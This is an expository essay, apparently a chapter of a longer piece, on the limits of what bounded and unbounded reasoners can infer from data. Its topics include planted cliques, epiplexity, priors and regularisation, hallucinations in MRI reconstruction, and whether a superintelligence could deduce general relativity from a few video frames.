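Nobody has proved that a fast method for smaller cliques is impossible, but mathematicians have proved that several broad families of methods fail. One family is low-degree polynomials, which include procedures such as counting triangles of mutual acquaintances. Wein regards their failure as a reason to expect that a fast method would need a major breakthrough or may not exist, but warns against overconfidence. The evidence from another family, sum-of-squares relaxations, is slightly weaker because, as Kunisky and Mao point out, the proofs do not quite cover every clique size below √n.

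Many hidden patterns have no such gap. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) studies networks in which each link carries a noisy number instead of a yes or no. Assuming an unproved conjecture, it finds a gap for cliques and for thick paths and cycles. It finds no gap for stars, spanning trees and perfect matchings (which pair off all the nodes), so fast methods work almost as soon as detection is possible.

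An agent with unlimited computation would find any clique that the network determines. A real superintelligence might discover a better algorithm, if one exists. But if the conjecture is true, greater ingenuity would not help it find the smaller cliques in very large networks, even though the data determine them.

### Information that computation seems to create

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as a measure of what a reasoner with limited computing time can learn from data.

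The definition starts with a time limit T and considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible values of the data X within that limit. Describing the data with the help of P takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus log₂ 1/P(X) bits for the details that it fails to predict. Let P* be the program that makes the expected total smallest:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

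Epiplexity is the length of that program, S_T(X) = |P*|. Time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits needed to specify the remaining details, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. A million coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either.

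Finzi and colleagues introduced the measure to resolve what they call a paradox. By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source, and a fixed calculation cannot increase ordinary entropy. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules and ended with megabytes of learned strategy, yet these limits seem to imply that it learned nothing.

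Pseudorandom generators, fixed programs that stretch a short random seed into a much longer string, give the clearest mathematical example. If the seed has k bits and the string has n, the ordinary entropy of the string is at most k bits. But without the seed, no polynomial-time observer can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling the string from n coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such observers the generator raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits. Nearly all of the increase is apparent randomness, and it contains almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

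One experiment looked for calculations that produce something learnable. It used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The experiment applied each of three rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models, on 100 million tokens per rule, to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity low. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as training continued, and epiplexity was high.

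For an unbounded agent, the three tasks are equally trivial. The first row determines the last under every rule, so the conditional entropy is zero, and the agent only has to apply the rule 48 times. Another experiment, with rule 54, showed the same thing on a small scale. Models that predicted the final row directly learned more patterns as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because a short program could now predict the final row.

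None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, which concerns information about a target outside the data. Epiplexity measures the length of the program a limited observer needs to predict the data well, without reference to any outside target. A calculation can increase that length by producing consequences that the data already implied but the observer couldn't have foreseen. Finzi and colleagues themselves say that the kind of information AlphaZero produced is neither Shannon information nor algorithmic information.

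One of their experiments shows both limits. They applied rule 30 four times to random rows of 32 cells and trained a model to predict the result from the starting row with its first h cells deleted. With enough training, the model's average error settled at h bits, which is the uncertainty that the missing cells create. More computation could not reduce the error further, because the model had seen nothing that identified the deleted cells. The computation needed to reach h bits grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model tried all 2^h ways of filling the gap and discarded those that conflicted with each new cell of the result.

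### Receivers that can reason

If a reader can deduce many facts from one sentence, a few bits might seem to carry more than Shannon's theory allows. The physicist Richard Feynman once said that if a catastrophe destroyed all scientific knowledge, the one sentence he would leave for survivors is that all things are made of atoms, with a few words on how atoms attract and repel. *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory* (Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example and then works out how much communication a receiver who can reason needs.

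Their model has a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who share a finite list of possible worlds. Alice knows a sentence S, Bob knows a weaker sentence R that follows from it, and Alice wants Bob to be able to prove a sentence Q. Every sentence is true in some of the worlds and false in the rest. One sentence proves another exactly when the other is true in every world where the first is true. Let p_s, p_q and p_r be the average fractions of worlds in which S, Q and R are true. The smallest average number of bits that must pass between them, divided by the number of worlds, approaches

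Λ(p_s, p_r − p_q), where Λ(a,b) = a log₂((a+b)/a) + b log₂((a+b)/b)

as the list of worlds grows. A method that achieves this cost always exists. The proof that nothing can beat it requires further assumptions, mainly that the sentences treat each world independently and in the same way.

Suppose there are a million worlds and Bob knows nothing at first, so p_r = 1. Alice's sentence S is true in 15 per cent of the worlds, and the sentence Q that she wants Bob to prove is true in half. Telling Bob everything she knows would take about 610,000 bits, and telling him exactly which worlds satisfy Q would take a million. The formula gives about 507,000. Alice saves bits because she can send any sentence between S and Q in strength, chosen from a short list prepared in advance. Bob can then usually prove more than he needed to. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?*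 notes that this could be a security risk.

Lastras and colleagues also prove that when Alice wants to convey everything she knows, the limit is the same whether or not she knows what Bob already knows. In a cruder model, Bob believes something incompatible with Alice's knowledge. The ratio of the communication needed to correct him to that needed to inform an ignorant Bob grows without bound as his false belief becomes more specific.

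None of this lets Bob get beyond the evidence. The sentence he ends up with follows from S, and if S is true in 150,000 worlds, he cannot work out by reasoning which one is real. The work is about how little Alice needs to send to pass on conclusions to a receiver who will fill in the steps. Feynman's sentence has the same limit. The survivors would know from it what to look for, but they would still need experiments to find the mass of an atom.

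### How people misjudge what the evidence determines

People both underestimate and overestimate how many candidates fit the evidence. Some find a unique answer where there are many. Shannon mentions the supposed ciphers in Shakespeare's plays, which enthusiasts read as secret messages about Francis Bacon. He considers a proposed solution trustworthy if it makes sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious otherwise. The same test applies to home-made decoding methods. If a decoder chooses among 1,000 options at each of ten points, the method has nearly 100 bits of freedom and can be expected to extract readable English from almost any string of up to about 31 letters, whether or not anyone hid a message there.

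Failing to find an answer doesn't prove that the evidence lacks it. Shannon observes that new methods had often broken ciphers designed to resist every known attack. Similarly, suppose that a game generates its dice rolls from a 64-bit seed using a known program. The rolls would look to the players like those of real dice. But forty rolls supply about 103 bits, far more than the seed contains, so almost certainly only one seed fits. An agent with unlimited computation that had seen those forty rolls could predict all the rest.

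Clues that seem worthless alone can also be enough when combined. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so placing a photograph within one square kilometre of it takes about 27 bits. A clue that fits half of the remaining places supplies one bit, so 27 such clues, from the plants to the road markings, would be enough. Picking out the writer of an anonymous text from eight billion people takes 33 bits, which small habits of spelling and phrasing could supply. The bits add up only if each clue rules out places or people that the others left in, so two signs of a Mediterranean climate supply little more information than one.

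Sometimes there are too few clues to identify a place or a person. Photographs of two rooms in the same hotel chain, with the same furniture and the curtains drawn, can differ only by noise, and a one-word reply could come from almost anyone who knows the language.

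## When prior knowledge singles out one answer

When the clues run out and several candidates remain, an agent can still choose between them using what it knew beforehand. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much of three substances a sample contains. One instrument responds to the first and third substances, another to the second and third, and both read 5:

x₁ + x₃ = 5
x₂ + x₃ = 5

The first two amounts must be equal, but nothing fixes their size, so every triple of the form (t, t, 5 − t) fits. Of these infinitely many triples, only (0, 0, 5) has a single non-zero entry, so it must be the answer if the laboratory receives only pure samples.

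If the sample were a mixture, (2, 2, 3), both instruments would still read 5, so the rule "choose the pure sample" would return (0, 0, 5) and get all three amounts wrong.

The readings give no warning because, like the round shadow, they don't change the relative probabilities of the remaining candidates. Suppose the amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 5, so there are six candidates, from (0, 0, 5) to (5, 5, 0). An agent believes that each substance is absent with probability 0.9 and is otherwise equally likely to be present in any amount from 1 to 5. After the readings, it gives (0, 0, 5) a probability of 97.6 per cent and (2, 2, 3) about 0.05 per cent. But if the supplier picks each amount at random from 0 to 5, the six candidates are equally likely, and the agent is right only one time in six despite its 97.6 per cent confidence.

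### Penalties and sparse answers

Engineers build such preferences into their methods through regularisation, which Haltmeier and Hwang (2026), in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, describe as penalising undesirable properties of the solution. A standard form, Tikhonov regularisation, picks the x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖²

where A is the forward map, y is the evidence and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the entries. The first term measures disagreement with the evidence and the second measures the size of the answer. The number α sets how much disagreement the method will accept for a smaller answer.

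This removes the instability. In the first section, an error of one part in twenty thousand in one reading moved the solution of two equations from (1, 1) to (0, 2). With α = 0.0001, Tikhonov regularisation returns values within 0.0001 of 1 for both unknowns, with or without the error. But if the true values had been 0 and 2, the altered reading would have been correct, and the method would still have returned roughly 1 and 1.

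The penalty also picks one answer when several fit the readings equally well. For the three substances, a very small α gives about (1.67, 1.67, 3.33), the candidate with the smallest sum of squares. If the penalty adds up absolute values instead of squares, the answer is (0, 0, 5). Both answers fit the readings, so we can't tell from the readings which penalty is better. Each penalty corresponds to a prior. Minimising squares gives the most probable answer when the amounts and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, and α is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the amounts.

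Haltmeier and Hwang set out a convergence guarantee for Tikhonov regularisation. Under mild conditions, as the noise shrinks to zero and α shrinks more slowly than the square of the noise, the answer approaches the smallest candidate that fits the exact data. This limit is the true target only if the true target is that smallest candidate.

Compressed sensing is the best-understood case in which a prior singles out one answer. It recovers sparse targets, in which at most s of the n entries are non-zero, from far fewer than n measurements. Whether recovery is exact depends on which changes to the target leave every measurement the same. For the three substances, these changes are the multiples of (1, 1, −1), because adding one unit of each of the first two and removing one unit of the third alters neither reading.

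If two different targets with at most s non-zero entries gave the same measurements, the difference between them would be an invisible change with at most 2s non-zero entries. The measurements therefore identify every such target uniquely if and only if every invisible change has more than 2s non-zero entries. In the laboratory, every invisible change affects all three substances, so two different pure samples, which differ in at most two substances, always give different readings. If samples can contain two substances, different samples can give the same readings, as (0, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 0) do.

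Trying every combination of entries to find the sparsest answer is infeasible for a large target, so practical methods minimise the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. This finds every sparse target exactly if, for each invisible change and each choice of s positions, the absolute values of the change at those positions add up to less than the absolute values elsewhere. Adding an invisible change to a sparse target can lower the sum at the target's non-zero positions by at most the size of the change there, and it raises the sum elsewhere by the full size of the change there. Under the condition, the increase is always larger, so the true target has the smallest sum. In the laboratory, the two sums are 1 and 2, so the method recovers every pure sample.

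If a target has a million entries and a thousand are non-zero, about 15,000 random measurements are normally enough to recover it by minimising the sum of absolute values. An agent with unlimited computing power could search directly for the sparsest answer and would need only 2,000 measurements, if they were exact.

The data can sometimes show that the assumption of sparsity is false. If the sample had been (2, 3, 3), the instruments would have read 5 and 6, which no pure sample can produce. With whole amounts from 0 to 5, there are 200 possible mixtures, and only 15 of them give readings that a pure sample could also give. The laboratory's sample, (2, 2, 3), is one of those 15, so its readings can't show that the assumption is false. When there are thousands more measurements than non-zero entries, a sparse answer is so unlikely to fit by chance that finding one is strong evidence for sparsity.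 For the same reason, a codebreaker can trust a readable message that is much longer than the unicity distance.

### A preference for short programs

Sparsity suits some problems and not others. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a simplicity prior intended for all of them. It gives an object x the probability

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x and |p| is the program's length in bits. A computer that took its program from coin tosses would print x with exactly this probability. The shortest program contributes 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, and the whole sum is larger than this by at most a constant factor. So each extra bit in the shortest description roughly halves an object's probability. AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section, uses a prior of this kind.

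The prior depends on the programming language. If a 20-bit program translates one language into another, switching between them lengthens a description by at most 20 bits, which can change a probability by a factor of about a million. This matters less over time to an agent that forecasts a long series of events, because it can test its forecasts against each new event. But when candidates are tied, the evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities, so any advantage the language gave one of them at the start remains. Someone could design a language in which the one-bit program "0" outputs the mixture (2, 2, 3) and every other program begins with a 1. An agent using that language would give that mixture a prior probability of at least one half.

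No algorithm can compute the prior exactly either. A program that could calculate the complexity of any string could also print ever longer incompressible strings, which the second section showed is impossible. An agent with a halting oracle could calculate K(x), but any other agent has to approximate it, for example with file compression.

An agent could also misapply the prior by ignoring what it knows about the source. Of the 4.4 million sequences of ten die rolls that add up to 35, five threes followed by five fours is one of the simplest, but dice are no more likely to produce it than any of the others. A Solomonoff reasoner that had seen records of many other dice would learn this and give the sequences nearly equal probabilities, so its chance of picking the right one would again be about 1 in 4,395,456, as in the second section.

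### Running a chaotic process backwards

If simplicity is to help anywhere with the past, it should help when the starting point really was simple. Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, tested this on retrodiction, which means inferring earlier values of a series from later ones. They used series in which a known rule produces each number from the previous one. One rule is the logistic map:

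f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.35, three steps give 0.91, 0.3276 and 0.88111296. Someone who sees only the last number and knows the rule can work backwards, but a typical number has two possible predecessors:

0.5 ± √(0.25 − x/4)

The number 0.88111296 could have come from 0.3276 or 0.6724, and each of these from two others. Three steps back, there are eight candidates: 0.02303, 0.05667, 0.2688, 0.35, 0.65, 0.7312, 0.94333 and 0.97697. Only 0.35 and 0.65 are short decimals; the other six are rounded here because their digits never end.

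Anyone who expects a short decimal can narrow the eight candidates to two, 0.35 and 0.65, which reduces the uncertainty from three bits to one. The last bit can't be recovered. The rule multiplies x by 1 − x, so both numbers give 0.91 on the first step and agree at every later step, and neither is simpler than the other.

Dingle and colleagues argue that a simple starting value should stand out more as the number of steps, n, grows. The rule, n, the final value and a candidate's position in the list are enough to describe any candidate. With 2ⁿ candidates, the position usually takes about n bits. Most candidates can't have a much shorter description, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits. The true start's complexity, K(x₀), does not grow with n. At most about 2^(K(x₀)) candidates are simpler than the true start, so their share of the list, at most about 2^(K(x₀))/2ⁿ,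 shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Suppose the start has a 10-bit description. After 30 steps there are about a billion candidates, but only about a thousand of them can be as simple as the start. An agent that guesses among those is far more likely to be right than one that guesses at random from the full set. After 300 steps, though, there may still be a thousand simple candidates. The extra steps add complex candidates that the agent can dismiss, but they don't help it choose among the simple ones.

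Dingle and colleagues note that this argument reaches the same conclusion as Occam's razor without invoking it. This is true of the mathematics, since any start with a finite description eventually falls into the simple minority. But someone who sees a particular number after 15 steps doesn't know how complex the start was, so they can't tell whether 15 steps are enough, and ranking the simple candidates first still assumes that they are.

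The tests ran for up to 15 steps, which gives up to 32,768 candidates. They used the length of a candidate's digits after file compression as a stand-in for its complexity. Three of the four rules had 100 starting values with one or two decimal places.

The method worked very well on the logistic map, but Dingle and colleagues call the reason somewhat trivial. The wrong candidates are mostly irrational numbers whose digits look random, so no ordinary compression program can shorten them.

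The tent map is a fairer test. It doubles numbers up to 0.5 and sends larger ones to 2 − 2x, so many wrong candidates are also short decimals. When candidates were ranked by simplicity, the true start's rank got worse for the first three steps, then levelled off while the list kept doubling. In one example, a start of 0.68 reached 0.96 after seven steps and ranked seventh of the 128 candidates that lead to that value. Eight of the 128, including 0.07, have two decimal places. Simplicity therefore reduced the uncertainty from seven bits to three, and the ranking within those eight carries no information.

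The Bernoulli map, which doubles a number and drops any whole part, gave similar results. Starting values with four, six, eight and ten decimal places took progressively more steps before the method saved any bits, as expected from the argument.

The last rule, the Julia map, squares a complex number and adds a constant. The true starting number ranked first in nearly all of 256 trials, though that count presumably treats ties as first place. The trials included both a number and its negative, which have the same square and so produce the same list of candidates. No fixed ranking can put each of them alone at the top of that list.

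Dingle and colleagues also tried a method that ignores digits and looks for candidates far from their neighbours, because an outlier can be described briefly by its position in a ranking of outliers. The method saved a few bits on the logistic map, mainly for starting points near 0.5, where candidates are scarce. It saved none on the tent and Bernoulli maps, because the candidates are spread evenly. On the Julia map it saved none for up to five steps and many bits for more than five, though it still failed for some starting points.

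The digit method also needs an exact final value. Starting from 0.35, the number after 15 steps has 32,768 decimal places, more than any physical instrument could read. Almost all real numbers have infinitely long descriptions, so a starting value drawn at random from the whole interval would be no simpler than the other candidates.

Dingle and colleagues describe working out the start as impossible if someone takes the final value first, lists the candidates and picks one of them at random to be the start. All the candidates are then equally likely, so nobody can do better than guess. With a final value of 0.88111296, a person who always answers 0.35 would be right one time in eight. The rule, the final value and the list of candidates are the same as before, so whether simplicity is useful depends on how the start was chosen.

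### Realistic details that the data do not show

Today's image reconstruction methods learn their priors from examples. Haltmeier and Hwang explain that a simple penalty can't capture what real images look like. In X-ray tomography, the ideal prior would cover every physically plausible pattern of tissue in a patient, but nobody can write down such a prior. A neural network trained on many scans learns an approximation of it, and its reconstructions often look better than classical ones.

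Reconstructed images can also contain details that were never in the patient. Haltmeier and Hwang distinguish hallucinations that contradict the measurements from those that agree with them but add details the measurements alone don't support. An investigator can detect a contradiction by computing the measurements the image would have produced and comparing them with the actual data. Hallucinations that agree with the data pass this test, and Haltmeier and Hwang consider them to some extent unavoidable.

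*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) works out how large these must be. Its prior is a set of realistic images. The feasible set for a measurement y contains every realistic image that could have produced y with noise below a stated level, so it is the candidate set without the unrealistic images. The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between any two of its images. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

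In the laboratory, a prior that allows only pure samples leaves one candidate, so the diameter is zero. If a sample may contain up to two substances, (0, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 0) both remain, and they are 8.66 apart. The safest guess is halfway between them, at (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), with an error of 4.33 either way. But that guess is unrealistic because it contains all three substances. An agent that insists on a realistic answer has to name one of the two candidates and risk an error of 8.66.

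The theorems generalise this choice. They assume a continuous forward map with added noise of limited size, and most of them concern methods whose pictures are realistic and consistent, meaning that each picture would reproduce the measurement to within the noise. A method hallucinates a detail when it returns something close to the true image plus a false detail, and far from the true image itself. Iagaru and colleagues prove that:

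- A consistent method can hallucinate a detail only if adding the detail changes the noise-free measurement by at most twice the noise level.
- A realistic and consistent method hallucinates a detail on one image exactly when it is too accurate, for the same measurements, on the image that really has the detail.
- Such a method never hallucinates a detail larger than the worst-case kernel size.
- If a measurement's feasible set has a diameter above zero, then for any size below half that diameter, a method that returns only realistic images will hallucinate a detail of that size on some image in the set. This holds if its answers barely change under noise, or if they are consistent and close together.

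The last result establishes that some image in the feasible set would come out wrong, but not how often such images occur, so a method it applies to could still be right for almost every patient. The result also doesn't apply to a method that returns a blurred compromise no one would mistake for a real image, or a varied collection of candidates instead of one. Radiologists don't want either of these from a scan, but both would reflect more accurately what the data show.

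The MRI experiment used more than 16,500 brain images and simulated a scan eight times faster than normal, which skips many of the usual measurements. Iagaru and colleagues found no two images similar enough to count as candidates for the same measurement, so they made their own pairs by copying a detail from one brain into another and keeping only the part of that detail that the fast scan can't detect.

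Blood vessels and a cyst of the pineal gland could be added or removed in this way, and the altered images still looked realistic. A standard reconstruction network produced nearly the same picture for the original and altered brains, and neither picture showed the cyst. The scan did detect much of a larger mass, so a network couldn't have left it out and still matched the data. After the detectable part was removed, what remained no longer looked like the original mass.

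To measure the errors, Iagaru and colleagues replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The theoretical minimum for the network's worse error on each pair is half the distance between the two images. The actual error was of the same order of magnitude but rarely as low. It sometimes exceeded the full distance, probably because two images don't represent the whole feasible set well. The results depend heavily on whether the altered brains were realistic, which Iagaru and colleagues judged by eye.

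The match was closer for satellite images. The task was to sharpen images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5, so each measured value had to yield 16 new ones. Iagaru and colleagues divided 179 image pairs into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 metres across, and looked for different sharp patches that fitted the same blurred one. A recent generative model's errors were close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that it was returning something near the middle of the feasible set and leaving out sharp detail.

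The blurred image might not show whether buildings were in good repair, in which case no method could determine it from that image alone. Removing a group of houses did leave a visible trace in the blurred image, so a consistent method could be trusted to show that something stood there. One search found that a blurred patch could be farmland in the middle of a forest. The surrounding trees make this unlikely, but the patch itself doesn't rule it out.

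It is less clear how often this happens in hospitals. Iagaru and colleagues write that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, citing a clinical evaluation by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. That study compared standard scans with faster ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial system from Siemens Healthineers. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of the fast sequences and no worse than in the standard ones in 95.7 per cent. New artefacts appeared in 84.8 per cent of the fast sequences, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent.

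An artefact is any feature produced by the imaging process, so these figures don't mean that 84.8 per cent of the sequences showed a false lesion. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other sequences from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions. The new evidence corrected an error caused by the prior.

Other reports on the technology are more favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, and four neuroradiologists rated their quality without knowing which scans were the fast ones. But such ratings are a weak test for hallucination, because a convincing false detail would get a good score. Zeller explains in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a guide from the manufacturer, that the system must agree with the raw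 data and tends to smooth regions that would otherwise be very noisy. It could still invent details that the data neither confirm nor contradict. A clinical review by Haller et al. (2025), *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, warns that lesions may be invented or disappear at very high rates of acceleration, where the feasible sets should be largest.

### Where a superintelligence would get its prior

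A superintelligence would presumably learn most of its prior from records of earlier cases, as reconstruction networks do. To that extent, the prior is evidence from before the measurement. An agent that knows a shop's stock from its past sales, for example, has information about the next object, and the limits in the second section apply to the sales records and the shadow together.

Earlier records can help decide between tied candidates only if they contain something that distinguishes those candidates. Suppose the laboratory has a million old pairs of readings, all of them 5 and 5, and has never analysed a sample in any other way. A supplier that always sent (0, 0, 5) and one that always sent (2, 2, 3) would have left the same archive. An agent could not work out which supplier the laboratory had, however long it studied the archive, but a full analysis of one old sample would rule out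 one of the two. MRI networks can learn what brains look like because hospitals also make slow, complete scans.

The old cases also have to come from the same kind of source as the new one. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network reconstructed the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training, because no two images in the collection had the same blurred version. With enough noise, some blurred digits became ambiguous, and a network reconstructed a 4 as a 9, which was in the training set.

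Before an agent can learn from its first observation, it needs initial probabilities or a language in which to measure simplicity, and its designers or training process will have supplied these. Long experience can correct these starting assumptions wherever they affect predictions that the agent can check. The success of simple physical laws is experience of this kind, but it is poor evidence that a sample is pure or that someone's preferences are simple. If two candidates make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever observe, the starting assumptions determine which one the agent favors, so two superintelligences with different assumptions could disagree permanently.

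A wrong prior can be worse than none. In the laboratory with the random supplier, an agent that admits ignorance gives each of the six candidates a probability of 1/6, so learning the truth gives it 2.6 bits of information. The agent that expected pure samples gets 8.3 bits on average, because it had given most of the possible answers almost no chance. We can detect such an error by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its record on cases where the truth later came out. This is feasible for scans, satellite images, and any other target that someone can eventually examine directly.

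## How much physics three video frames could reveal

Physicists can test a proposed law of nature only by comparing its predictions, and those of rival laws, with what happens. They have no reference to check it against, as a hospital does when it checks a fast scan against a slow one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story interrupted by an argument about the real world, makes the best-known claim about how little a superintelligence would need to see.

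The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. One day stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as bits and look for regularities. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are nearly the same, and the first two differ in only 7 bits. After 16,384 bits the string starts to roughly repeat, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The changes stop after 256 rows, so the grid contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive.

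After years of analysis, two theories lead. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, like the rows of cells in the third section. Anyone can fit a complicated model to the whole grid, so the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to confirm the five-dimensional theory over its rival. The third grid provides the first information about acceleration, and the scientists have to make major revisions to their equations of motion. By the fifth, new grids look almost exactly as expected.

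Yudkowsky then writes that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory that mass and energy curve space and time, and that falling objects follow the curvature. The superintelligence might still think Newton's older theory more likely, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". If the camera showed a bent blade of grass, one frame might be enough.

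He accepts that there are limits. An agent can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. (If it thinks the bit will be 1 with probability p, it expects to eliminate 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.) A redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version. And an agent can't learn about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across the worlds the agent considers probable.

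These limits are consistent with the proofs in the second section. Yudkowsky objects only to assuming that people are already close to a limit because one exists. He thinks even the clever civilisation in the story falls far short of an agent that weights every computable theory by its simplicity and updates all the weights on every bit.

A more efficient agent needs less data. An agent that eliminates half of the remaining theories with each bit can reduce a billion theories to one in 30 bits, while an agent that eliminates a quarter needs 73. But neither can eliminate any more theories once all those that remain predict the same bits.

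### Considering a theory and establishing it

An agent can consider a theory without any observations. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it, and an agent that went through all theories in order of length would reach general relativity without seeing any video. To rank the theory first, the agent must find it more probable than each rival, though that probability may still be small if there are many rivals. To establish the theory, the agent must find it far more probable than all its rivals combined, which normally takes observations that the theories predict differently.

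Observations can make a theory probable enough for an agent to consider without favoring it over other theories that predict the same observations. Suppose relativity has a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and all the theories that would produce exactly the frames the agent sees, including relativity, have a combined prior of 2⁻⁴⁹⁰. Once the agent has seen the frames, relativity has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, which is surely enough for an agent with plenty of computing power to consider it. But if a simpler theory that would produce the same frames began with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁹⁵, it now has a probability of one in 32, so it is still 32 times as probable as relativity.

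titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He takes the passage to mean that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the agent's list, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make relativity fairly probable. This goes beyond the original wording, which doesn't say how probable relativity would be. titotal defends his reading on the ground that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations without having deduced anything. He has a point, because if "consideration" meant only having thought of the theory, the third frame would be irrelevant. The claim is interesting only if the frames raise relativity's probability.

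### What the camera can measure

Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the distances the apple has fallen in three successive frames. If it accelerates at a constant rate g and the frames are a time t apart, then

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = gt²

The left side is called the second difference. At 30 frames a second, with g = 9.8 metres per second squared, this difference is about 1.1 cm. If the picture is 720 pixels high and covers a metre of height, that is about 8 pixels, so even a cheap webcam can detect the acceleration.

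Three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, though, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions. The agent needs a fourth frame to test this. It also can't convert pixels into centimetres from the motion alone, because an apple twice as large and twice as far away, with twice the acceleration, would produce the same pictures. The apple's mass is also unknown, since light and heavy objects fall at the same rate without air.

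Newton's law of gravity makes a more specific claim than that things accelerate downwards. It states that any two masses m₁ and m₂ attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant of nature. The Earth's centre is about 6,400 km below the apple, so gravity is slightly stronger at the bottom of a one-metre fall than at the top, by about 3 parts in 10 million. This changes the second difference by about 3.4 nanometres, or one 400,000th of a pixel.

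An agent with many videos could try to average out the errors. If it could locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, it would need well over a billion falls to reduce the random error to the size of the effect. Averaging wouldn't remove the error from air resistance, which isn't random. After a fall of one metre, air resistance reduces the apple's acceleration by one to two per cent, roughly 50,000 times the change the agent is looking for. The agent would have to model air resistance almost perfectly to find the effect.

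The table compares these effects with two others. The relativistic correction in the last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on the square of the ratio of the apple's speed to the speed of light.

| Effect | Size in the second difference | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Downward acceleration | 1.1 cm | 8 |
| Air resistance after a one-metre fall | about 0.2 mm | about 0.1 |
| Change in gravity over one metre | 3.4 nanometres | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
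| Pull of another apple half a metre away | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ m | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Relativistic correction for the apple's speed | about 10⁻¹⁸ m | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

### Other explanations for the fall

titotal accepts that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two of them, for example, markings near its centre would move further than those near its edge, and some would disappear on one side as others appeared on the other. This would be enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. His objection is that the downward acceleration has many possible causes. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, or pull on some unseen property similar to electric charge. Perhaps objects simply accelerate unless something stops them.

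An accelerating spaceship is especially hard to distinguish from a planet. Einstein built general relativity on the principle that nobody can tell gravity from acceleration within a small enough region. An agent could tell the two apart by how gravity changes with height, but that effect is only 3.4 nanometres.

titotal also argues that Occam's razor counts against Newton here, because the theory requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. This is weaker than it sounds. A simplicity prior penalises long descriptions, not large objects, and a program needs only a few more bits to specify a mass of 10²⁴ kg than a mass of 0.1 kg. Still, a theory with a planet in it is somewhat longer than a rule that everything accelerates downwards, and the frames do nothing to make up the difference.

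Even if masses attract, the frames don't show how the force depends on distance. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* points out that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength falls as 1/r². titotal agrees that this makes the law worth considering, but replies that three frames contain no evidence that gravity varies with distance at all.

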